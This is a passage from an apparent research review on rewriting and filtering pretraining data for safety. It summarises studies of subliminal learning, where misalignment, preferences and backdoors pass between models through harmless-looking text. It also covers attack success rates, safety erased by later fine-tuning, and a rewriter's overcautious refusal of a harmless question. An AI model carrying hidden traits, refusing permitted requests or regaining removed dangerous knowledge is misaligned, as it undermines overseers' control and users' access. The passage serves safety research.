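Some of the human style survived the rewriting. After Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the rewritten posts, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to recognise 31% of the fine-tuned model's replies as machine-written, compared with about 4% before fine-tuning.

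### How many facts survive

The experiment with invented companies is a better test of retention than any single example, because a model could learn the answers only from the training text. Besides the secret names, the 10,000 company descriptions contained public facts, the names of the companies and their current chief executives. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned small Gemini models on questions and answers made from the raw descriptions, on a rewritten version, and on a version redacted by a commercial service that detects personal details.

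| Training text | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32% | 26% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |
| Redacted | 0% | 0% |

The redaction service removed people's names whether or not they were secret, and the model learned nothing useful. Rewriting kept most of the public facts, but the share of public questions the model answered correctly fell from 32% to 25%, a drop of about a fifth. Jiang and colleagues call the two results comparable and don't explain the difference.

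They also report that a model fine-tuned on the rewritten 4chan posts scored 92% on a quiz about facts from the original posts. That is weaker evidence, because Gemini produced both the quiz and the rewritten posts from the same prompt. The prompt had it list the true facts in each exchange, turn them into questions and answers, and then rewrite the exchange while preserving those facts. Any fact Gemini left off its list was also missing from the quiz, so losing that fact in the rewrite could not lower the score. For example, suppose the posts contain 100 facts, Gemini lists 50, and the fine-tuned model learns 46 of those. The model would score 92% on the quiz despite learning only 46% of the facts.

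Some of the questions also require no knowledge of the posts. One asks which restaurant has the Grand Slam menu (Denny's), and another asks whether people generally consider the weather in California good. The fine-tuned model scored higher than it did before fine-tuning, so it learned something, perhaps including the expected style of answer. But Jiang and colleagues did not give the quiz to a model trained on the raw posts, so we can't tell from the 92% how much information the rewriting lost.

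### Whether a model needs to see abuse

A model that never sees abuse may be unable to recognise it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal representations scored slightly lower with the strictest filter (0.73 out of 1) than without filtering (0.78). SafeLM's higher attack success rate after training on only the safest pages also suggests this.

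*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* provides the most direct test. The researchers trained models with about a billion weights on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture.

Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal space, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

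E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

The entanglement of a pattern's direction is 0 if it is at right angles to every other pattern's direction, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with that of something harmless, so that suppressing toxicity also damages the harmless feature.

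In the larger models, probes detected toxicity on average about one percentage point more accurately after training with 25% 4chan text than after training on clean text alone. The difference was much larger when the researchers steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 internal components away from the toxic direction. This table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means worse predictions of ordinary web text.

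| Steering | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is slightly unfair, because steering harmed the second model's predictions more. Strong steering raised that model's loss by 0.61, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.8. But the second model was also less toxic when the two models had similar losses. With medium steering, it had a toxicity of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering had a toxicity of 19.8 and a loss of 2.88.

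The benefit of including 4chan text depended on the treatment. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two models were almost equally toxic, scoring 39.3 for clean text and 37.6 for 10% 4chan. Training on preferences between pairs of answers left a larger gap, with 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 4chan model. Against deliberate attacks, the 4chan model did better only with steering, which reduced the attack success rate to 38.5%, compared with 46% for the clean model. The steered models became more toxic again when 4chan text exceeded 10%.

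The researchers kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models trained on 4chan were also trained on more text in total. Adding the same number of harmless forum posts instead would have shown whether some of the benefit came from more varied language. The researchers also didn't test whether rewritten abuse would work as well as the original. It might, since Sam and colleagues' models recognised harm more clearly after earlier training on rewritten text, refusals and markers. So even if models need some exposure to abuse, that isn't necessarily a reason to leave it unedited.

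### When the loss is the aim

The argument for exposure is much weaker for dangerous technical knowledge. A model can't recognise a slur without knowing the word, which also enables it to use the slur. But it doesn't need the ingredients or steps for making a nerve agent to recognise a request for one, only the knowledge that nerve agents kill people. The edit is meant to remove the recipe, because it would greatly help the model cause harm while barely helping it recognise the danger.

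A model that wasn't trained on the recipe for a weapon may miss a disguised request, such as a question about a single step that doesn't name the weapon. A developer can address this disadvantage by screening requests with a separate classifier that is trained on the recipe and never answers users. The overlap between dangerous and useful knowledge is a harder problem. Li and colleagues' models, for example, lost accuracy on harmless questions about drugs.

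Rewriting should remove information that would let someone do harm, such as a recipe or a secret name. It is a mistake to remove information only because it appeared near something harmful or because a classifier mistook it for something harmful. For example, the date of the Duluth lynchings doesn't help anyone commit murder, though it appears in an account of one, and a classifier may mistake a harmless tweet in African-American English for an insult.

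A rewriter can't be expected to know by itself which information to remove. In the companies experiment, the instructions specified that the incoming chief executive was secret and the current one was not. SafeLM's rewriter was instructed to keep every idea, so the missing date, place and souvenirs are faults by that standard. Even when information is removed on purpose, replacing it with something false is usually worse than leaving it out. "The company has not announced its next chief executive" keeps the secret as well as "Isabella Rodriguez" does, without teaching the model a wrong name.

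## What the rewriting model adds to the text

A program that rewrites a corpus from a word list adds little that the list's writers did not intend, because every word it inserts is on the list. The list can reflect its writers' opinions, as when Lu and colleagues paired "governor" with "matron", but anyone who reads the list can find that pair and change it.

Nobody can review a language model's changes to a text before it writes them. Some are easy to spot afterwards, such as the trees that Llama added to the account of the Duluth lynchings. Others show up only across thousands of pages. A rewriter might attach the same warning to every mention of alcohol, or make unnamed nurses women more often than human writers do. A model trained on the new text then learns these patterns as it does any others.

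Debiasing research contains less evidence of this failure than of the others, because most of the edits came from word lists. But one study did have a language model rewrite offensive text, with disappointing results.

### Rewriting toxic sentences or deleting them

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* examines whether toxic text makes a model more biased. Classifiers flagged 3.39% of the sentences in its corpus as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and agreed with the classifiers about the vast majority.

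They then made three new versions of the corpus and trained a model on each. For the first, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the flagged sentences, told to remove the toxicity "without changing its meaning". The researchers chose this wording after trying several prompts on 20 toxic sentences. They discarded the 0.42% of sentences that Llama could not clean up. For the second version they deleted all the flagged sentences, and for the third they deleted the same number of harmless ones.

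| Change to the corpus | Effect on measured bias | Effect on language performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the toxic sentences | Surprisingly small fall | Slight gain |
| Delete the toxic sentences | Significant fall | Slight loss |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Smaller fall than from deleting toxic ones, if any | Slight loss |

The third version shows that the smaller corpus alone does not explain why deleting toxic sentences reduced bias. Rewriting those sentences helped little, and the researchers suggest that Llama may have brought its own style and biases into the text.

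Another possible explanation is the instruction to keep the meaning. A polite rewrite can keep a stereotype, as the calm story of the uneasy bookseller did, whereas deleting the sentence removes the stereotype.

The second explanation seems more likely to me, given how little of the text Llama wrote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" goes with "she" 80% of the time in the original corpus and that Llama always writes "she". If Llama rewrites 3.39% of the sentences about nurses, the share rises only to 80.7%. Deleting the toxic sentences had a clear effect, so they evidently matter out of proportion to their number. But Llama's own biases could cancel most of that benefit only if its polite sentences were almost as biased as the hateful ones they replaced.

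The slight gain in language performance after rewriting may also have brought a little bias with it, hiding some of the reduction in bias. Among the nine small models compared, those that performed better also tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.83.

Having Llama paraphrase the same number of harmless sentences could help to separate these explanations, because any rise in bias would then have to come from Llama. The researchers did not try this. Qian and colleagues' perturber, which worked on the same corpus, shows that a model can rewrite text without making the next model more biased. But the perturber mainly changes group terms, so it can add less to the text than Llama can.

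### Preferences passed on through paraphrases

A careful reader can't always find the habits a rewriting model adds to a text, which makes them harder to deal with. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. They use the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a model acquires a trait from another model's text even though the text doesn't mention the trait.

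In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested paraphrases, which are much closer to rewritten web pages than numbers are. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They told the teacher that it loved a particular animal and should imbue its answers with that love. Then they had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning.

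A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal. A third model rechecked samples of the remaining paraphrases for the animals with the strongest effects and rejected about 2% of them.

The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no special instructions. This table shows how much more often the first copy chose the teacher's animal than the second.

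| Teacher's animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences disparaging the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

The disparaging sentences included claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. The student trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of these insults still chose dolphins about 52% of the time, compared with 34% for the student of the neutral teacher. The researchers found only seven dolphin paraphrases in which the teacher had softened or reversed the insult, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they checked. Training on text about dolphins doesn't explain the result either, since the neutral teacher's paraphrases did not significantly raise the preference.

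Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and the researchers picked those two for the test with insults. Only automatic judges checked the paraphrases for faithfulness, and they may have missed subtle differences in meaning. The teacher and student were also copies of the same model, and the teacher was told to express its preference. A developer who rewrites web pages would normally give no such instruction and would often use the text to train a different model.

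### The dispute over the mechanism

Whether paraphrases could pass traits to a different model depends on how subliminal learning works, and researchers disagreed about that throughout 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain it with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's internal activity. They calculate the teacher's vector as

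v_teacher = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)],

where h is the model's internal activity just before it answers. For the instruction "You love cats", this is the average change that the instruction makes while the model is continuing number sequences. The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes on the same prompts, without any instruction about cats.

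The two vectors pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they undid the change along the student's vector, the student lost more than half of its new preference. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the same ones that the vector could make an untrained model prefer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training produced the preference. The researchers found that a steering vector also explains the effect in datasets of code and paraphrases.

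On this account, a love of cats makes a model mention cats, which a filter can catch, and also slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which numbers the model picks. These slight changes depend on how that model stores its concepts. Another model stores them differently, so the same numbers would not push it toward cats. In support of this, Blank and colleagues found that a model's vector helped the model predict numbers it had written under the trait instruction. OLMo's vectors made that model worse at predicting numbers written by another model, Qwen.

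Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, put it down to a shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

Here W₀ is a grid of original weights, B and A are two much narrower grids, r is their width (the "rank"), and α controls the size of the change. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

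The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. Qwen originally named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended largely on the student seeing the same standing instructions in training and testing. At rank 32, removing those instructions from the test lowered the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues suspect that a small addition to the weights sometimes reproduces the teacher's number patterns by learning the preference that goes with them, instead of learning the patterns directly.

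These accounts are partly compatible. Blank and colleagues describe what the student learns, and they too found no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning. The two groups disagree more about how general the process is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile accident of certain settings, whereas Blank and colleagues found that students learn many kinds of steering vectors, even random ones, though sometimes more weakly under full fine-tuning.

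Lecture notes from MIT offer a third view, in which many weak correlations in the training data add up and strengthen tendencies the student already had. This would explain how harmless examples can have a noticeable combined effect. On this view, the student's existing tendencies matter as well as the teacher's.

### What this means for pretraining

Pretraining starts from random values and adjusts all of a model's weights, so if subliminal learning requires LoRA, it should not occur in pretraining, whichever model rewrites the text. If it works through vectors specific to one model, a developer should be safe when the rewriter and the new model are different. The third view implies more risk, because correlations that hold for many models could add up over billions of rewritten tokens.

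*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) weakens the case for both reassuring conclusions. Tang, Anand and Paulo found subliminal learning with full fine-tuning. They also found it between models with different starting weights, pretraining text and even designs. In their main experiments, students trained on number sequences written by a teacher with a favourite animal, while control students trained on numbers from a teacher without one. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more than every control did, and the median gain in those cases.

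| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

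Using a different model as the rewriter greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The effects between models were usually small, and the strongest ones among the Pythia models often appeared after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lies in how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. These still passed on 40 to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in four OLMo models. If prose works similarly, a rewriter could pass on a trait partly through how often it uses certain ordinary words, which nobody would notice by reading a single page.

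The effect may also depend on when in training a model sees the text. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Pythia, saved at different points in pretraining, on a teacher's numbers. Earlier copies generally picked up less of the teacher's preference, even when the same teacher could pass it on to later copies. A new model might therefore be hard to influence in this way at first and become more susceptible later. But this is only a possibility, because brief fine-tuning on numbers is very different from seeing rewritten pages throughout pretraining.

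Traits can cross between models more easily through ordinary prose, because the text can contain faint hints that any model would pick up. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer between models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Gisler and colleagues note that some associations with the trait remained in such text after filtering, so they required strict paraphrases. A safety rewriter usually has more freedom than their teacher did. If it writes about religion or politics, its leanings can enter through emphasis and choice of detail, without any hidden code.

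### Whether rewritten text all sounds the same

A rewriter could also make a corpus monotonous, especially if one model rewrites billions of words. The best figures, from Jiang and colleagues, are evidence against this.

Gemini's rewrites of 4chan posts shared about as little wording with one another as the original posts did. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many two-word sequences a pair of texts shares, the rewrites averaged 0.0038 and the originals 0.0037. The rewrites also varied more in meaning than conversations that Gemini invented. When each text was converted into a list of numbers representing its meaning, the average distance between texts was 1.1 for the rewrites and 0.99 for the invented conversations. Jiang and colleagues report that the rewrites were slightly more varied than even the originals. Plotted by meaning, the invented conversations formed several tight clusters,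 while the rewrites were spread out like the original posts.

The low overlap in wording makes it unlikely that Gemini added a stock phrase to a large share of the posts. Suppose each rewrite had 41 words, and one in five contained the same five-word warning. About one pair in 25 would share the warning. Each of those pairs would have four of its 40 two-word sequences in common, a score of 0.1, so the warning would add 0.004 to the average for all pairs, roughly doubling it.

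A shared opinion is harder to detect this way. If Gemini softened every complaint about immigration in different words, the rewrites could be as varied as the originals and still all lean the same way. SafeLM's rewriter also had more freedom than Gemini, so its output may be less varied.

Shao and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since GPT2-XL wrote less varied text after fine-tuning on their rewrites. But those rewrites came from a narrow collection of hateful statements, and the researchers did not also fine-tune the model on the unedited statements for comparison. The loss of variety might come from the subject matter as much as from the rewriter.

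### From favourite animals to harmful behaviour

Some harmful traits spread in the same way as a fondness for dolphins, at least when researchers create the right conditions. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to be misaligned, or harmful in many situations, and training on its number sequences made a student misaligned too. Gisler and colleagues recount that this happened even after numbers with negative associations were filtered out.

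Askin (2026) reports in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that the choice of data changes how much misalignment a student model inherits, while the teacher model determines which subjects and tasks the misalignment affects most. Misalignment spread more strongly when the teacher's probabilities guided the student's own writing than when the student trained on the teacher's text, which is the method safety rewriting resembles.

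*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that students can also acquire skills and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher to count letters in words. A student then got better at counting letters by training on the teacher's answers to general instructions.

A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, among other things. A teacher that preferred emerald could make its student lean more toward green than toward emerald. In 75% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. If harmful traits behave similarly, a developer who checks a new model only for the rewriter's known faults could miss related ones. But Zhao and Zhong, too, studied only teachers and students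 that started as the same model.

None of these experiments closely matches safety rewriting. In the misalignment experiments, researchers deliberately started with a harmful teacher. Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases passed on only animal preferences, and Tang and colleagues studied only preferences for animals, trees and colours. The evidence therefore shows that harmful traits can spread through harmless-looking text, but not that an ordinary rewriter would pass them to a different model during pretraining.

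The risk is greatest when a company uses a model to rewrite text and then fine-tunes a copy of the same model on the result. The fine-tuning could strengthen a fault in the model that nobody has noticed. Rewriting with a different model should help, and using several might too. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) traced most of the effect to the rare places where teachers with different preferences would choose different words or numbers. Mixing text from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect.

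Mixing rewriters would help less with faults they share, such as excessive caution. SafeLM's refusal dialogues reflect Llama's judgement of which requests deserve a refusal. A dialogue based on an error like Llama's misjudgement of the article about motorised sunglasses would train the next model to refuse a harmless question, even without a subliminal signal. The mistake would be visible in the text, but someone would have to find it among billions of words.

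## Why the removed behaviour can return after further training

A model trained on rewritten text may behave well when pretraining ends, but its training usually continues. The developer fine-tunes it to hold conversations, customers fine-tune it on their own documents, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Any of this fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that the developer rewrote the text to prevent.

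Suppose a developer balances the pronouns near "nurse" in the training data, and the finished model no longer assumes that nurses are women. If a hospital then fine-tunes the model on staff newsletters in which nearly every nurse is "she", the model can relearn the stereotype. Even if the hospital deletes the pronouns first, the model can relearn it from proxies such as "maternity leave". The stereotype can also return when a bakery fine-tunes the model on recipes that don't mention nurses, if the earlier training only suppressed it and the new training undoes that suppression.

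Experiments can tell these three routes apart. Later data can teach a stereotype to a model that never had it. Further training can uncover the old behaviour only if the model still holds it, but the new data can be about anything. If proxies are responsible, removing them from the later data should help prevent the behaviour from returning.

### Debiasing that partly lasts

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested whether a developer could reduce a model's bias once, before other people fine-tune it. They mostly studied hate speech detectors, which often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim".

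They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one collection of posts, with a penalty for relying on words that name a group. Training minimized

ℓ + α Σ φ(w, x)²,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction for post x when the group word w is deleted, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then discarded the model's final layer, which gives the verdict, and fine-tuned the rest on new posts without the penalty.

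The main test used 77,000 artificial sentences that name various groups. The bias score is the sum, over all groups, of the difference between the model's false alarm rate on sentences naming that group and its overall false alarm rate. A score of 0 means the rate is the same for every group. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
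|---|---|---|---|
| Final round only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both rounds, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both rounds, penalty in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final round only, with the penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

When both rounds of training used posts from the same source, much of the debiasing lasted. The penalty in the first round lowered the final bias score from 17.7 to 10.0. When the source changed, the penalty lowered the score only from 14.0 to 12.2 and from 8.3 to 6.9, and both drops are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Jin and colleagues mainly compare the debiased models with models that had only the final round, which makes the benefit look larger. Most of the difference between those models comes from the extra round of training on hate speech rather than from the penalty.

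The penalty did better on a second test, which used 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mention a group. It raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.3% for models whose training ended on Gab, and from 77.0% to 81.2% for those whose training ended on Stormfront.

The results also varied with the kind of bias. For tweets in African-American English, debiasing in the first round worked slightly better than debiasing in the final one. For gender stereotypes in coreference, adding a first round increased the bias from 8.0 to 10.5 if the round was ordinary and to 9.3 if it was debiased.

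Jin and colleagues suggest that some debiasing lasts because the penalty reduced both the influence of group words on the model's verdict and the gradient of that influence, meaning how sharply it responds to small changes in the weights. Early fine-tuning was therefore less likely to restore that influence. Freezing the debiased weights during the final round did not work as well. It reduced bias in one of three comparisons and increased it in the other two, perhaps because a model that can't adapt relies on cruder cues.

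### Bias that comes from the later data

A year later, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They changed RoBERTa in several ways before fine-tuning it, then tested whether the changes affected the fine-tuned model's bias. One task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, and the other was to judge whether a comment on Wikipedia's discussion pages was toxic.

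For occupations, they measured bias as the ratio

TPR(she) / TPR(he),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people in an occupation whom the model classifies correctly. A ratio below 1 for surgeons means that the model more often fails to recognise surgeons whose biographies use "she".

In one experiment, they skipped pretraining and started from random weights. The pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same as in the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93. If the bias had come mainly from pretraining, most of it should have disappeared. A model with random weights has no stereotypes to uncover, so it must have learned these from the biographies.

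They also tried a debiasing method that deletes the gender component from the model's representations of words, much as Bolukbasi's method does for word vectors. It reduced the model's bias before fine-tuning but had almost no effect afterwards. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she".

Steed and colleagues then estimated how much each source of bias contributes, using a regression of the form

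log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · (bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ · (share of "she" biographies) + controls.

A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Reducing bias before fine-tuning by as much as the debiasing method had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The contrast was smaller for toxic comments. A 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group was associated with 6.3% more false alarms about it, while a typical increase in the model's earlier hostility toward the group was associated with 3.7% more.

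These are correlations. The share of women predicts the bias, but when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed.

A likely reason is that other words in the biographies acted as proxies for gender. The researchers had already deleted the pronouns, so the model could only have learned gender differences from the remaining words. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tested this explanation by repeating much of the experiment with BERT. As before, balancing the biographies did not reduce the bias. They then searched for common words that BERT represents similarly to "he" or "she", and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. The fine-tuned model's bias fell for every occupation.

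The title of the 2024 paper claims more than the results support. In both studies, the pretrained model remained biased against a group even after every comment mentioning that group was deleted from the Wikipedia data. Steed and colleagues' model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. It had probably learned this from the web during pretraining, and fine-tuning data without the word contained nothing to correct it. A model that started from random weights did lose the old pattern of bias when all mentions were removed, but a few mentions were enough for it to relearn the pattern.

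### Why the studies disagree

Jin and colleagues trained a model to detect hate speech without relying on group words, then gave it a similar task. Steed and colleagues mostly altered a general-purpose model by adding random noise to its weights or deleting one component of its representations. Baksi and colleagues used only noise and random weights, so they did not test any real debiasing method before fine-tuning.

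Their measures also differ. A method can lower the average bias, as Jin and colleagues' penalty did, while the same groups remain the worst treated. Similarly, Steed and colleagues found with toxic comments that random noise slightly reduced the median bias, but the strongest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

Steed and colleagues regard the earlier results as consistent with their own. Jin and colleagues' debiasing is a form of fine-tuning, so its success fits the view that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. The case of "gay" suggests that pretraining still matters where the later data provides no alternative. This is some evidence that recent training mostly determines what a model does now, and pretraining what it falls back to.

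None of these three studies rewrote any pretraining text. The closest evidence is from Qian and colleagues, who found that pretraining on perturbed text still reduced bias modestly after ordinary fine-tuning, though their test used the same perturber that had rewritten the text. All of this research studied older models that classify text, and a chatbot that writes its own answers could behave differently.

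### Safety before and after a mathematics course

Safety researchers have a clearer way to check whether removed behaviour returns, because they can fine-tune a model on data unrelated to harm. Maini and colleagues measured attack success rates at three stages in both SafeLM and a model with the same design but ordinary pretraining.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
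| After pretraining | 44% | 11% |
| After safety training | Near zero | Near zero |
| After fine-tuning on school mathematics | Nearly four times as high as before | Slightly higher than before |

A model straight out of pretraining doesn't reliably follow requests, so the researchers first tested the models by turning harmful requests into unfinished texts and checking whether the models completed them. The models with and without safety pretraining differed greatly at this stage, but after safety training both refused almost everything. A developer who tested them only then would have concluded that safety pretraining made no difference. The difference returned after further training on mathematics.

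"Near zero" is probably a little too low. If the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8% after training on mathematics, it must have started at around 10%. SafeLM's stability also depends partly on the markers for unsafe content and the search program SafeBeam. Without them, its rate after that training was more than twice as high.

Maini and colleagues conclude that "alignment is not unlearning". They compare a model to an onion: later training can peel away faults near the surface, but not those the model absorbed early in pretraining. The mathematics result is consistent with this, since school mathematics contains no harmful advice for a model to learn.

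One of their other results fits this explanation less well. The model trained only on the safest pages complied at an even higher rate after the mathematics training, although it had seen much less harmful text, so it is hard to explain its compliance as a return of something it had absorbed from harmful pages. I think a better explanation is that models learn from all kinds of text to continue whatever a prompt begins. Safety training adds exceptions to this habit, and training on mathematics, where every question gets an answer, weakens them. Rewritten pages and refusals would then help by making caution part of the habit, so that safety depends less on the exceptions.

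Maini and colleagues also tested whether a developer could wait until fine-tuning to introduce the markers. After the mathematics training, the rate was about 30% for a model first trained on the markers in fine-tuning, and about 8% for a model that had them throughout pretraining. But the 8% figure matches the one for the full SafeLM, which was also trained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, whereas the other model had standard pretraining. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the whole programme than for introducing the markers early.

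### When to introduce the rewritten text

Sam and colleagues found that the best point in pretraining to introduce rewritten text depends on the method used to select words for the finished model's output. The best point would always be the very start if what a model learned earliest always lasted longest.

With ordinary sampling, models were safest at the first two stages when they trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, before the rewritten pages and refusals were introduced. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing them at 20% gave the best result, though introducing them from the start also worked fairly well. With SafeBeam, introducing them from the start was best at all three stages.

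The researchers also attacked the models with strings of nonsense characters optimised to make each model comply. A later start made the models considerably more robust when they used SafeBeam, but timing made no clear difference under ordinary sampling. So even with SafeBeam, the best timing for steering a model away from harm in normal use differed from the best timing for resisting attacks.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge before safety training. Safety training that comes too early might teach it shallow rules, whereas later training can build on concepts it already has. SafeBeam, by contrast, benefits from early practice with the marker.

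In these results, the models with the most safety material were not the most robust under ordinary sampling. This is some evidence against the idea, implied by the comparison of datasets to springs, that durability depends only on the amount of data. The differences may be less certain than they look, because the reported variation under ordinary sampling comes from generating answers several times with different random choices, and doesn't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

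Models that started immediately also scored higher on seven tests of ability, averaging 37.2% compared with 36.1% for models trained only on safe text, and they complied with slightly more harmless requests. A developer who uses ordinary sampling and expects customers to fine-tune the model might therefore start after about a fifth of pretraining, while one who uses SafeBeam might start immediately. But Sam and colleagues tried only three starting points, on models with 1.7 billion weights.

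### Removing knowledge instead of changing conduct

If filtering keeps a model from learning something, later training can't uncover it. The model has to learn it from new data or work it out from what it already knows.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion weights. They removed documents related to biological threats from 550 billion tokens of training text. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. Their more elaborate filter used less than 1% as much computing as training a model. They measured the models' knowledge with biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

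The filtered models knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered model but did about as well on unrelated tests. In one comparison, an unfiltered model answered 43.6% of the multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, and a filtered one answered 33.9%. Guessing would give 25%. On a harder version without listed choices to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the threat questions did not change. The comparison was an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, a kind of later training that scrambles a model's internal handling of a chosen subject, and its protection quickly failed. We would expect this if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still in the model, while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

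Deliberate retraining is a harder test because it supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount in absolute terms. It used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and anyone able to run 10,000 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

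Filtered models also found answers about as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against retraining combined with such a passage. The danger is limited when a person could read the passage themselves, but it is greater if a model can search for information and combine what it finds.

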